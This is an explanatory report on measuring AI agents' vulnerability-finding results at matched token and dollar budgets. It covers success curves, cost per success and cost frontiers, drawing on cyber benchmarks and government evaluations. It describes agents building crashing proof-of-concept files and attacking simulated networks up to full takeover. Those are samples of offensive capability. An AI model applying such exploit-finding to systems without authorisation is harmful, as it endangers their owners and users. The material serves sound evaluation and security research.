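# Reporting AI vulnerability-finding results at matched compute and cost

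## What a vulnerability-finding result measures

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owners never intended, such as crash, leak data or run an attacker's commands. Security researchers have long looked for these flaws by hand and with automated tools, and in the last few years they have also used AI systems. Companies, universities and government testers now publish figures for how well each system does. These figures are hard to compare because they depend on how much effort the testers allowed as well as on the system. A system that searches for a day will usually find more than the same system stopped after ten minutes, and ten tries will usually find more than one. Comparing two results fairly therefore requires stating the effort behind each and, where possible, making it equal.

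### Flaws, proofs and agents

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) gives a small example in which a program reads a file. The first byte selects a mode, the second byte gives a length *n*, and the rest is data. In mode 1, the program copies *n* bytes into a buffer that has room for eight. Before copying, it checks that the file holds *n* more bytes, but not that *n* is at most eight. The copy therefore overruns the buffer whenever the first byte is 1 and 8 < *n* ≤ size − 2, where size is the length of the file in bytes. The shortest such file has eleven bytes: a 1, a 9, and any nine bytes.

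That eleven-byte file is a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates that a vulnerability is real. Reading the code gives only a suspicion, since a check elsewhere might block the path, but running the program on the file shows whether it does. A one-byte overrun may do no visible harm, so testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that halt the program and report an error when it touches memory it should not. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) places the proof of concept between discovering a vulnerability and fixing it. The older automated way to discover vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes.

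Some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) describes a web platform on which one user could delete another user's project because the code did not check who was making the request. The proof of concept is a short series of requests that deletes the project.

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands and see the results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's work as a cycle: the model reads its memory of the task and chooses an action, the computer executes the action, and the output goes into memory for the next round. In bug hunting, the agent repeatedly reads code, forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes excerpts from the trace of an agent that had to trigger a flaw in a function for reading MNG image files. The agent knew the function's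 name and that one part of the file had to be shorter than five bytes. It searched the source for the function, worked out how the program parses that part, came across a sample MNG file, installed a viewer to inspect the raw bytes, and built a malformed file. The file didn't cause a crash, so the agent added a null byte and ran the program again. This time the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. Runs can be long. The 200 that Lu and Chen recorded, under harder conditions, averaged about 165 requests to the model.

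### Four tasks that go under one name

The task in that trace is to trigger a bug that someone else has already found, which still takes skill. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from open-source projects. For each one, the agent receives the code from before the fix and a description with a median length of 24 words. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

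When the task is to find an unspecified bug in a given program, the agent gets no description of the vulnerability. It gets the code, perhaps with a note on where input enters, and has to work out what is wrong. By Wang and colleagues' counts, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities with the description and 3.5% without it, in the same scaffold. Both rates are now out of date, but the two conditions differed only in the information supplied.

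Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The solver must break into a small system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, includes 40 of these puzzles, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. In one, a login page leaks the password, and a sloppy comparison in the source code lets the solver skip the one-time passcode. The solver knows that each puzzle has a solution and that the system is there to be broken.

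Attacks on a simulated network test a longer chain of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, calls these networks cyber ranges. Experts build them for AISI from hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the time a human needs to complete it at 20 hours, much of it spent stealing credentials and moving between machines.

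Only the search for an unspecified bug is vulnerability finding in the strict sense. Reproducing a known bug tests the second half of the job, which is proving that the bug exists. Puzzles and ranges involve some discovery, but they also test many other things, so a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to reading code.

These categories overlap, though. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives the agent the type of vulnerability and the source files to review, which is less information than a description. Its runs nevertheless found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models found unintended attack paths in a range whose builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Attacking a range of that kind is much closer to real discovery than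 attacking The Last Ones.

Mixing tasks can make a comparison meaningless even when one laboratory does all the testing. The security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on three suites. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on real software and hardware with no planted flaw, scored an average of 59% on multi-stage attack scenarios, and scored 100% on small, well-scoped tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation. Any of these figures could be presented as the headline result.

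### The parts of a run

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of one. The agent uses tokens at every step, including when it opens a source file, reasons about the buffer, and reads the crash report. Lu and Chen's 200 runs used 776.6 million tokens, an average of about 3.9 million each.

The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory and controls when a run ends. Many authors call it a harness, which is easily confused with a fuzz harness, the entry point through which a test program feeds input to the code under test. Scaffolds differ in ways that affect bug finding, such as whether they offer a debugger or only a command line. The Cybench scaffold showed the model only its original instructions and the last three exchanges, so an agent that had read a length check five steps earlier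 could no longer see it unless it had kept a note.

An attempt is one independent run of an agent on one task. An agent that tries an eleven-byte file, gets no crash and then tries a twelve-byte file is still on its first attempt. The second attempt begins when the testers clear the agent's memory and restart the task.

The budget cap is the limit on tokens, turns, time or money at which the testers stop an attempt. Lu and Chen stopped attempts after 7,200 seconds. An agent that has understood the overflow by then but not yet written the file counts as a failure, as does one that never opened the right source file.

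Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each action or answer. At low effort, the model might give the program a long file that the length check rejects, while at high effort it might first derive 8 < *n* ≤ size − 2, spending more tokens on that step.

When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, compaction replaces the earlier part with a summary so that the run can continue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The outcome can depend on what the summary keeps. For example, if it includes the eight-byte buffer but omits the check on the file's length, the agent has to read the caller again.

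Success feedback tells the agent during the run whether its answer was correct. On mathematics, medicine and software tasks, McFadyen and colleagues ran every model both with this feedback and with only a confirmation that the answer had been saved. Bug hunting often provides half of this signal without any added feedback, because a sanitizer crash is easy to notice. This partial signal can mislead. In the task of Wang and colleagues, the agent sees whether the vulnerable version crashed, but its score also depends on whether the fixed version runs without crashing. A missing permission check causes no crash, so the agent must judge for itself whether it has found a vulnerability.

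### What "40% of the bugs" leaves out

If a company announces that model X found 40% of the bugs, a reader who knows which of the four tasks the model ran would still need to know the following.

- The list that makes up the 100%. Nobody knows every vulnerability in a real program, and *SWE-Test* (2026) treats any share of a fixed list as a biased measure for that reason: an agent that finds a real but unlisted bug gets no credit. *MobileCybench* (2026) avoids the list by running 495 executable checks of security properties on 13 Android applications, which can catch flaws unknown to the people who wrote the checks.
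- The test for "found". Lu and Chen ran OpenAI's Codex agent on ten tasks. It scored 80% if any crash counted and 50% if the fixed version also had to survive the same input.
- The number of attempts at each bug, and whether one success among them was enough.
- The budget cap, its unit, and how many attempts ran into it.
- The scaffold, with its tools and its method of compaction, and the reasoning effort.
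- The help: descriptions, file names, entry points, success feedback.
- The money spent, failed attempts included.
- The false alarms, and the human hours that went into rejecting them. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 loose on the current versions of 431 projects, it triggered 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities.

Extra attempts alone can raise a weaker model's score to match a stronger one's. If a model has a 10% chance of finding each bug in a single attempt, and attempts are independent, then five attempts find it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Another model might find 40% of the bugs on the first try. Both could be reported as finding about 40% of the bugs, though the second model is about four times as likely to succeed in any given attempt. *CT0* (2026) rules out plotting best-of-several scores and single-attempt scores on one axis, and says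 that a puzzle score published without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

### Equal tokens or equal money

A token-matched comparison gives each system the same number of tokens per task, while a cost-matched comparison gives each the same spending per task. Both are common ways to equalize budgets, but they can rank the same two models in opposite order.

Token-matched and cost-matched comparisons can rank two models differently and both be correct. In a hypothetical example, model A costs $10 per million tokens and model B costs $2. With five million tokens per task, A solves 50 of 100 bugs at $50 per task, and B solves 40 at $10 per task, so A wins the token-matched comparison. But $50 buys 25 million tokens from B, and if the longer search raises B's total to 55 bugs, B wins the cost-matched comparison.

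Token-matching shows researchers which model gets further with the same amount of reading and writing. It suits tracking progress from one generation of models to the next because price cuts do not affect it, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for that use. It does not equalise compute, since a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. Cost-matching shows how many bugs a buyer or an attacker can find for a given sum of money, but its results go out of date whenever a supplier changes its prices.

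A comparison reported in dollars may actually measure token use. Irregular found successful runs of GPT-6 Astra "substantially less expensive" than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that both models cost the same per token. The comparison therefore reflects how many tokens each model used, and a customer's bill could look quite different. When every run uses the same model, spending can stand in for token use. Wang and colleagues compared four scaffolds at about $2 per task, all with GPT-4.1, so equal spending meant roughly equal token use.

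### Why one score at one budget seemed enough

Before 2026 most evaluators chose a modest cap, ran everything under it and published one number. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt of at most 15 rounds at each Cybench puzzle. A year later Wang and colleagues allowed 100 rounds. Evaluators kept caps low partly to save money. Even at 100 rounds, one pass of one model through all 1,507 vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' benchmark cost about $3,000.

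The practice also looked safe because, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget rarely changed results until recently. Many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so longer runs mostly just cost more. The traces of Wang and colleagues fit this account. Successes came disproportionately in the early steps, failures clustered between steps 80 and 100, and runs commonly failed by using up the limit on unproductive attempts.

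Such evidence is incomplete because a run that stops at step 100 cannot show what would have happened at step 300. The assumption held while models did stall early, but according to AISI, it apparently stopped holding in November 2025, when new models began to achieve further successes with much larger budgets. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues still found many evaluations reporting a single score at a single restrictive budget.

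## The mathematics of success curves, cost per success and cost frontiers

Evaluators can plot success against budget instead of reporting one score at one budget. This requires logs but no extra runs, because attempts run to a high cap also provide the results for every lower cap. For example, an agent that succeeds after 3 million tokens would also have succeeded under a cap of 4 million and would have failed under a cap of 2 million.

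### From run logs to a curve

McFadyen and colleagues build the curve in two steps. First they give each attempt *i* a score at every budget *t*. The score is 0 until the token count κᵢ at which the attempt first succeeds, and 1 from then on. An attempt that never succeeds stays at 0. The success curve is the mean of these scores over all *N* attempts:

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, otherwise 0

y(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

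Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a bug, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two fail. The success curve rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million. The denominator includes the two failures at every budget. Otherwise, the curve would end at 100% for any system that succeeded at least once. If a task gives partial credit, a partly successful attempt counts as a fraction of a success.

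Using one long run to estimate success rates at lower caps assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under those caps. An agent that can see how many tokens it has left might skip a slow check when few remain, so evaluators would have to run such an agent separately at each cap.

The formula also counts a success that the agent later abandons. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts that had no success feedback, counting only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A bug hunter who saves every input that crashes the program loses few findings this way. The risk is greater for flaws that cause no crash, because the agent may find a real flaw and then dismiss it.

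### The slope at the cap

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain, in percentage points, over the second half of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts points per doubling into points per tenfold increase. If a curve rises from 33% at 25 million tokens to 36% at 50 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1 point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

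That threshold is a convention, and in small samples a single attempt can change how a curve is classified. Their capture-the-flag data have 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model, so each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the success rate. If one attempt succeeds in the second half of the budget, the slope is 0.94 and the curve counts as nearly flat, but if two succeed, the slope is 1.9 and it counts as still rising.

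A curve that is still rising at the budget cap gives only a lower bound on what the system can do. Some of the attempts stopped there might have succeeded later, and because earlier successes still count, a larger budget can only raise the curve or leave it level. A slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in budget makes a further gain likely, but it doesn't guarantee another 10 points from the next tenfold increase.

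A flat curve is less conclusive than it looks, because the attempts may have hit another limit, such as a cap on turns or a timeout. In the main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, a guard also ended an attempt when the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Many attempts that count as failures at 10 million tokens had therefore used far fewer. To interpret a flat stretch, a reader needs to know why each failed attempt ended.

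### Why equal gains cost exponentially more

AISI found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The success rate is then y(t) = a + b × log₂(t), where *t* is the token budget and *b* is the gain per doubling. For example, a system that solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling would solve 25% with 2 million, 30% with 4 million and 50% with 64 million. The first 5-point gain takes an extra 1 million tokens per attempt, and the last takes an extra 32 million. The pattern must eventually stop because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

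On such a curve, the gap between two systems can be correctly stated as a difference in points or as a ratio of budgets. If system B runs 15 points below system A and both gain 5 points each time the budget doubles, B needs three more doublings, or eight times the budget, to match A. A company could correctly call A "15 points better" or "eight times cheaper", and can advertise whichever sounds more impressive.

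Fuzzing researchers had observed this pattern before language models were used to find bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the timestamps rather than running larger clusters, so a bug found after eight minutes on one machine counts as found after one minute on eight machines. This assumes that the machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

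With the time fixed, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, the linear fit accounted for over 97% of the variation. Finding the same bugs sooner took much less additional compute. One machine needed almost six hours to produce crashes in 166 fuzzing runs. If that time falls in proportion to the number of machines, 512 machines would need less than a minute.

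Both results follow from one formula. If a random input triggers a given bug with probability *p*, then *n* inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare bug this is close to zero while *n* is much smaller than 1/p, reaches 63% at n = 1/p, and approaches certainty soon after. The expected number of bugs found is the sum over all the bugs in the program:

expected bugs found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

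If the bugs differ greatly in difficulty, so that the easiest needs about 1,000 inputs, the next 2,000, the next 4,000, and so on, each doubling of *n* adds roughly one bug to the total. This holds even though the chance of finding any single bug goes from nearly zero to nearly certain over a few doublings. Böhme and Falk simulated this with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs. A single bug gave a steep curve that levelled off, and 1,000 gave an almost straight line. They note that the rule fails if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally hard to find.

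The same mixture of difficulties might explain why AISI's curves are close to straight, though the analogy between fuzzers and agents is loose. A simple fuzzer has the same chance of success with every input, while an agent learns from its failed inputs and can also get stuck. If the explanation holds, the curve is straight for the set of tasks as a whole but not for each task. An evaluator who uses tasks of more uniform difficulty should then see a different curve from the same model.

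The fuzzing result also implies that if defenders fix every bug a tool finds on a given budget, an attacker with the same tool and budget will find little that is new. On a log-linear curve, if defenders found five extra bugs by using a hundred times as many machines, an attacker would need a hundred times as many machines as the defenders to find about five more.

Extending such a line beyond the measured budgets is risky. In the XML library libxml2, one of the programs Böhme and Falk tested, the amount of code the fuzzer reached grew slowly and then jumped. They let those runs continue for three months and found two straight stretches. Using only the first to forecast the second would have worked poorly.

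### Cost per success

A success curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds within a budget, but a buyer also wants to know what each success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes Expected Cost per Success, the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the same quantity for language models in general as C/R, where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so C/R is the expected cost of getting one success.

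Irregular argues that a low success rate can hide an affordable attack. One advanced model solved a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of attempts. At $3.81 per attempt, that comes to $224 per success, which many attackers could pay. The average successful attempt cost only $2.87, because a successful run ends as soon as it reaches the goal, while a failed one usually continues to the limit. Reporting $2.87 as the cost of solving the challenge would understate it by a factor of 78.

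The result depends on the budget cap. In the following invented example, testers make 100 attempts at one bug, log each attempt up to $20 of spending, and then work out what they would have spent and found under lower caps.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | about $100 | $50 |
| $5 | 25 | about $440 | $18 |
| $20 | 35 | about $1,465 | $42 |

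At the $5 cap, the 75 failures cost $375 in total and the 25 successes cost $65. At the $20 cap, the 65 failures cost $1,300, the 25 early successes still cost $65, and the 10 late ones cost $100.

Under the $1 cap, almost all the money goes to reading code and getting the program to build, in attempts that end before this work can lead to a success. Raising the cap to $5 costs another $340 and yields 23 more successes, at about $15 each. That is below the existing average of $50, so the average falls. Raising the cap to $20 costs another $1,025 and yields 10 more successes, at about $103 each, so the average rises. A higher cap lowers the cost per success only while each extra success costs less than the current average.

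Late successes are expensive because many of the attempts still running will never succeed. According to AISI, the model in such an attempt may have already made a fatal mistake, followed a false trail, or been given a problem it cannot solve at any budget. AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success fell and then rose in their data on difficult challenges.

The cheapest cap can be the wrong choice for establishing the limits of a system's ability, because a test capped at $5 would report 25% for a system that can reach 35%. Cost per success also counts only the money lost on failed attempts. Irregular points out that an intruder on a closely watched network may get only a few tries before the defenders notice, so the chance of success per try matters more than the price. Searching a private copy of open-source code carries no such risk, so cost per success suits bug hunting better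 than it suits attacks on live systems.

Pooling cost per success across tasks can hide the expensive ones. Suppose an agent finds bug A in every attempt, at $1 per attempt, and bug B in one attempt out of 100, at $20 per attempt. After 100 attempts at each, the testers have spent $2,100 on 101 successes, or about $21 per success, but A costs $1 per success and B about $2,000. The testers could also cut the average to $1 by dropping B from the suite.

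When no attempt succeeds, the ratio has no finite value, and Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. That amount gives a rough lower bound on the cost per success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/n. After many failures, the cost per success is therefore probably at least a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success suggests a cost of at least about $3,300 under the same cap. The bound is almost uninformative if the evaluator gave up after spending $2.

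### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with $20 for the bug in the table could make one attempt with a $20 cap, four with a $5 cap, or twenty with a $1 cap. If attempts are independent, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ applies again, with *p* now the chance that one attempt succeeds. The single attempt succeeds 35% of the time. With four attempts at 25% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%, and with twenty attempts at 2% each it is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%. Four attempts do best here because a fresh start is more likely to succeed than continuing a run that has probably gone wrong.

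A different bug could reverse the result. If the agent needs $8 of work just to understand the file format, no number of $5 attempts will find the flaw, while one $20 attempt might. McFadyen and colleagues compared these strategies by splitting a total token budget *B* into *k* attempts of *B/k* tokens each, and found that the benefit of splitting varied widely with the kind of task. Two results with equal total spending can therefore differ because one evaluator ran fewer, longer attempts than the other.

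Estimating the chance of success in *k* attempts takes some care when there are few attempts to work from. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. McFadyen and colleagues use a standard estimator that averages over every possible choice of *k* attempts from the *n* that were run, of which *c* succeeded:

chance of at least one success in *k* = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

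Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two successes in five attempts, three of the ten possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate for two attempts is 70%. The simple formula with p = 0.4 gives 64%.

The most common mistake is to apply 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to an average over different tasks. A model might score 25% because it finds each bug a quarter of the time, in which case four attempts find 68% of the bugs on average. It might also score 25% because it always finds the same quarter of the bugs and never finds the rest, in which case further attempts find nothing new. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately before averaging.

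Attempts can also affect one another. According to Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, repeated sampling works in environments where actions leave no permanent trace. A fresh copy of a program meets that condition, but a live server may not, because the first attempt can lock an account or prompt an administrator to install a fix. Passing notes from one attempt to the next also breaks independence, by making later attempts more likely to succeed. Attempts can also share a fault, such as a test machine that lacks a library the program needs, which makes them all fail.

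Retries increase false alarms as well as successes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist, twenty attempts produce at least one such report 64% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether false positives in grading could explain the gains from retries on Humanity's Last Exam, one of their benchmarks, in which a language model grades answers to expert-level questions. The grader wrongly accepted about 0.05% of incorrect answers. Even if those errors were independent, they would inflate a ten-attempt score by only 0.5 percentage points. Most of the errors fell on a few questions, which reduces the inflation further. Bug reports can't be graded that reliably unless someone runs a proof of concept.

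### The cost frontier

A plot of success against cost shows which of several systems are worth considering. The cost frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. In an invented example, system A costs $1 per bug attempted and finds 20% of bugs, B costs $5 and finds 25%, C costs $10 and finds 50%, and D costs $12 and finds 45%. A, B and C are on the frontier, but D is not, because C costs less and finds more.

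A stricter version of the frontier also excludes B. A buyer could send five bugs out of every nine to A and the other four to C, chosen at random. The average cost would be $5, the same as B's, and the success rate would be 33%. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, draw their frontier this way, as a line that bends in only one direction. A company scanning thousands of programs could use this mixture, but it is less useful to someone with a single program to check, who has to choose one system.

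Each system in this example is a single point, but a system with an adjustable spending cap traces a curve, and two curves can cross. Suppose system E finds 30% of bugs at $1 per bug and gains 6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, while system F finds 10% at $1 and gains 26. Both find 36% at $10, but at $100 E finds 42% and F finds 62%. Accurate tests at $1 and $100 would therefore rank the systems in opposite orders. The frontier follows E up to $10 and F beyond it, so an evaluator who tested only at $1 would reject the system that finds more bugs at larger budgets.

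Economists have long used such frontiers, which they call Pareto frontiers. Kapoor and colleagues began using them to evaluate AI agents in 2024 because leaderboards that ranked agents by accuracy alone favored expensive designs. They reran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple strategies. One, "warming", ran the same model up to five times, making its output slightly more random each time. Another, "escalation", started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one whenever the code failed the example tests.

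None of the three published agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Two cost over 50% more, and the third over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, because plain retrying also raises it. Their evidence comes from short problems that supply example tests, where retrying is unusually effective, and they acknowledge that more elaborate designs may help on harder programming tasks. A new bug-hunting scaffold that spends $50 per bug should still have to beat an ordinary one that also has $50 to spend on retries.

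The same paper separates the fixed cost of tuning an agent from the variable cost of each run. If tuning costs *F* and each run costs *v*, the average cost per run over *n* runs is v + F/n. In the paper's question-answering experiment, tuning for cost as well as accuracy paid for itself after 1,350 tasks. A carefully tuned bug-hunting scaffold could therefore be on the cost frontier for a company that scans code every day but not for a researcher with one target.

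A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a larger scale, with 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model was on it in only one of the nine, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven. Those models are now old, but the results show that a model's place on the frontier can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of its eight benchmarks with dollars and in three with tokens. The study did not cover cybersecurity, so it offers no direct evidence on which systems find bugs most cheaply.

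The practice has since spread to other fields. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots separate frontiers for cost and time. In security testing, Irregular notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of all attempts and of successful attempts on the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. It also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave cost per success on Irregular's challenges. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives an expected cost per success for each challenge the models solved.

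### How much a few attempts can establish

Each point on a success curve is a proportion estimated from a sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates consistent with an observed proportion, and it remains reasonably accurate when the counts are small. In the table of 100 attempts, the 2 successes at the $1 cap are consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 7%. The cost per success could therefore be from $14 to about $180, so the table's $50 is a very uncertain estimate. At the $5 cap, the 25 successes are consistent with a true rate from 18% to 34% and a cost per success from roughly $13 to $25. Cost per success is least certain when successes are rare, and those estimates tend to attract the most attention.

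Repeated attempts on one task give less information than the same number of attempts on different tasks. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, a 40% success rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way if all 355 attempts were independent. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a given task, five attempts give no more information than one, and the margin grows to about 11 points. For most real suites, the margin is somewhere between the two.

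Resampling, also called the bootstrap, handles this without a formula. The evaluator draws 71 tasks at random from the 71, allowing repeats, keeps all five attempts for each task drawn, and recomputes the entire curve. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values at each budget form a band around the original curve. This band estimates how much the curve could change with other tasks of the same kind. To estimate the uncertainty for these 71 tasks alone, the evaluator keeps the tasks fixed and resamples the attempts within each.

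To compare two systems, the evaluator should run both on the same tasks and resample the difference between their curves. Much of the uncertainty in each curve comes from the difficulty of the chosen tasks, and that part largely cancels in the difference. Two curves with overlapping uncertainty bands can therefore still differ reliably. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to establish the true rates, and that more attempts could shift its curves and plateaus.

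When evaluators plot many systems from a few attempts each, some will land on the frontier by chance. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ran every agent five times and excluded one only when another was significantly better on both cost and accuracy. Under that rule, a system slightly below the frontier remains a candidate unless more attempts show that another is significantly better on both measures.

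## Counting tokens, dollars and human time

Evaluators mostly plot success against tokens or dollars, and each can mean several things. A token count may or may not include text the model has already read, and a dollar figure may be an actual bill, an estimate from a price list, or the most a run could have cost.

### Kinds of token

Input tokens are the text a model reads in a request, such as instructions, source code and crash reports. Output tokens are the text it writes, including the reasoning tokens it uses to work through a problem before acting. Suppliers often hide reasoning tokens from the customer.

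Most of the input in a long run is text the model has already processed, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the scaffold sends the history again each time. Suppliers offer prompt caching to avoid reprocessing all of it. They store the processed text (a cache write) and reuse it in later requests (a cache read).

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests while looking for one bug. The first contains 21,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each later request contains 1,000 more tokens than the one before, 300 written by the model and 700 from the commands it runs. The last request contains 120,000 tokens, but the 100 requests together contain 7.05 million. The table uses the December 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*.

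| Token type | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 120,000 | $5.00 | $0.60 |
| Cache reads | 6,930,000 | $0.20 | $1.39 |
| Output | 30,000 | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | 7,080,000 | | $2.59 |

An evaluator could correctly report that this run used 7.08 million tokens, 150,000 tokens excluding cache reads, or 30,000 output tokens. A cap of 1 million total tokens would stop it after 28 requests, but it would finish well under a cap of 1 million output tokens. Total tokens also grow faster than the number of requests. Unless compaction shortened the history, a run of 200 requests would use about 24 million tokens, 3.4 times as many as a run of 100.

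Researchers count tokens in different ways. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives each system the same number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and reports input tokens separately. That rule works poorly for bug hunting, because an agent that reads fifty source files before writing anything would appear to have done almost no work. Lu and Chen add input and output tokens together, including the history in each request.

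They also count cached input only once, since some providers' records include it in the input total and list it again separately. Anthropic's usage records can lead to undercounting instead, because they put uncached input, cache writes and cache reads in three separate fields. A reader who took the "input_tokens" field for the total would miss nearly all the input in the run above.

The same text can produce different token counts because models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. Anthropic notes that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than earlier tokenizers did. At 35%, 10 million tokens would hold as much text as 7.4 million did before. Evaluators can run the target's source code through both tokenizers and publish the ratio of the token counts.

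A budget's label can also differ from the limit the agent faced. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) studies coding agents with limited working memory. In one set of runs, the researchers set the limit at 25% or 50% of the most memory each task had needed without a limit. But a 6,000-token minimum overrode both settings, so the "25%" and "50%" runs had the same limit. According to the paper, its earlier and later budgets are also not comparable, because the researchers changed how they counted tokens.

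Many scaffolds use a second, cheaper model to summarise the history or rank suspicious files, and its tokens belong in the total too. In one of Lu and Chen's configurations, spending on the main model fell by 39%, but total spending rose by 15% once the second model was included. Evaluators should list each model's tokens separately, because the models differ in size and price.

A judge is a model that grades answers. If it filters bug reports before a person sees them, its tokens should be counted with the agent's, because a user would have to pay for them too. If it only scores the benchmark afterwards, its tokens are part of the cost of testing.

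### From tokens to dollars

The model bill for a run is the sum, over all token types, of the number of tokens times the price:

cost = uncached input × price + cache writes × price + cache reads × price + output × price

Announcements usually give only the input and output prices, which can mislead. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens, twice as much as for Opus 5.5. But cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens on both models, so the run in the table would cost $3.79 on Fable 5.2, only 46% more than on Opus 5.5.

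Without caching, the same run on Opus 5.5 would cost $28.80. The cache can also expire during a run. Anthropic's cheaper cache lasts five minutes, so if compiling the program or running a fuzzer takes longer, the next request has to store the whole history again. At 120,000 tokens, that costs $0.60 instead of about $0.02. Two evaluators could therefore get different bills for the same work because one has a slower build machine.

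Other options change the price of every token. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, and double for faster output on some models. The batch discount works for a judge grading finished runs, but is of little use to an agent, which has to wait for each reply before it can act again.

Prices also change. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, records that Claude Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while its successors Mythos 5 and 5.1 cost $10 and $50. The cost-tracking company CloudZero puts Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40. Announced changes may not happen, as when Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at a price that was due to rise after August 2026, then made that price permanent.

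A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper result. According to CloudZero, token prices fell 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the cost of a finished job at maximum reasoning effort roughly doubled. If the mix of token types stayed the same, each job would have used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

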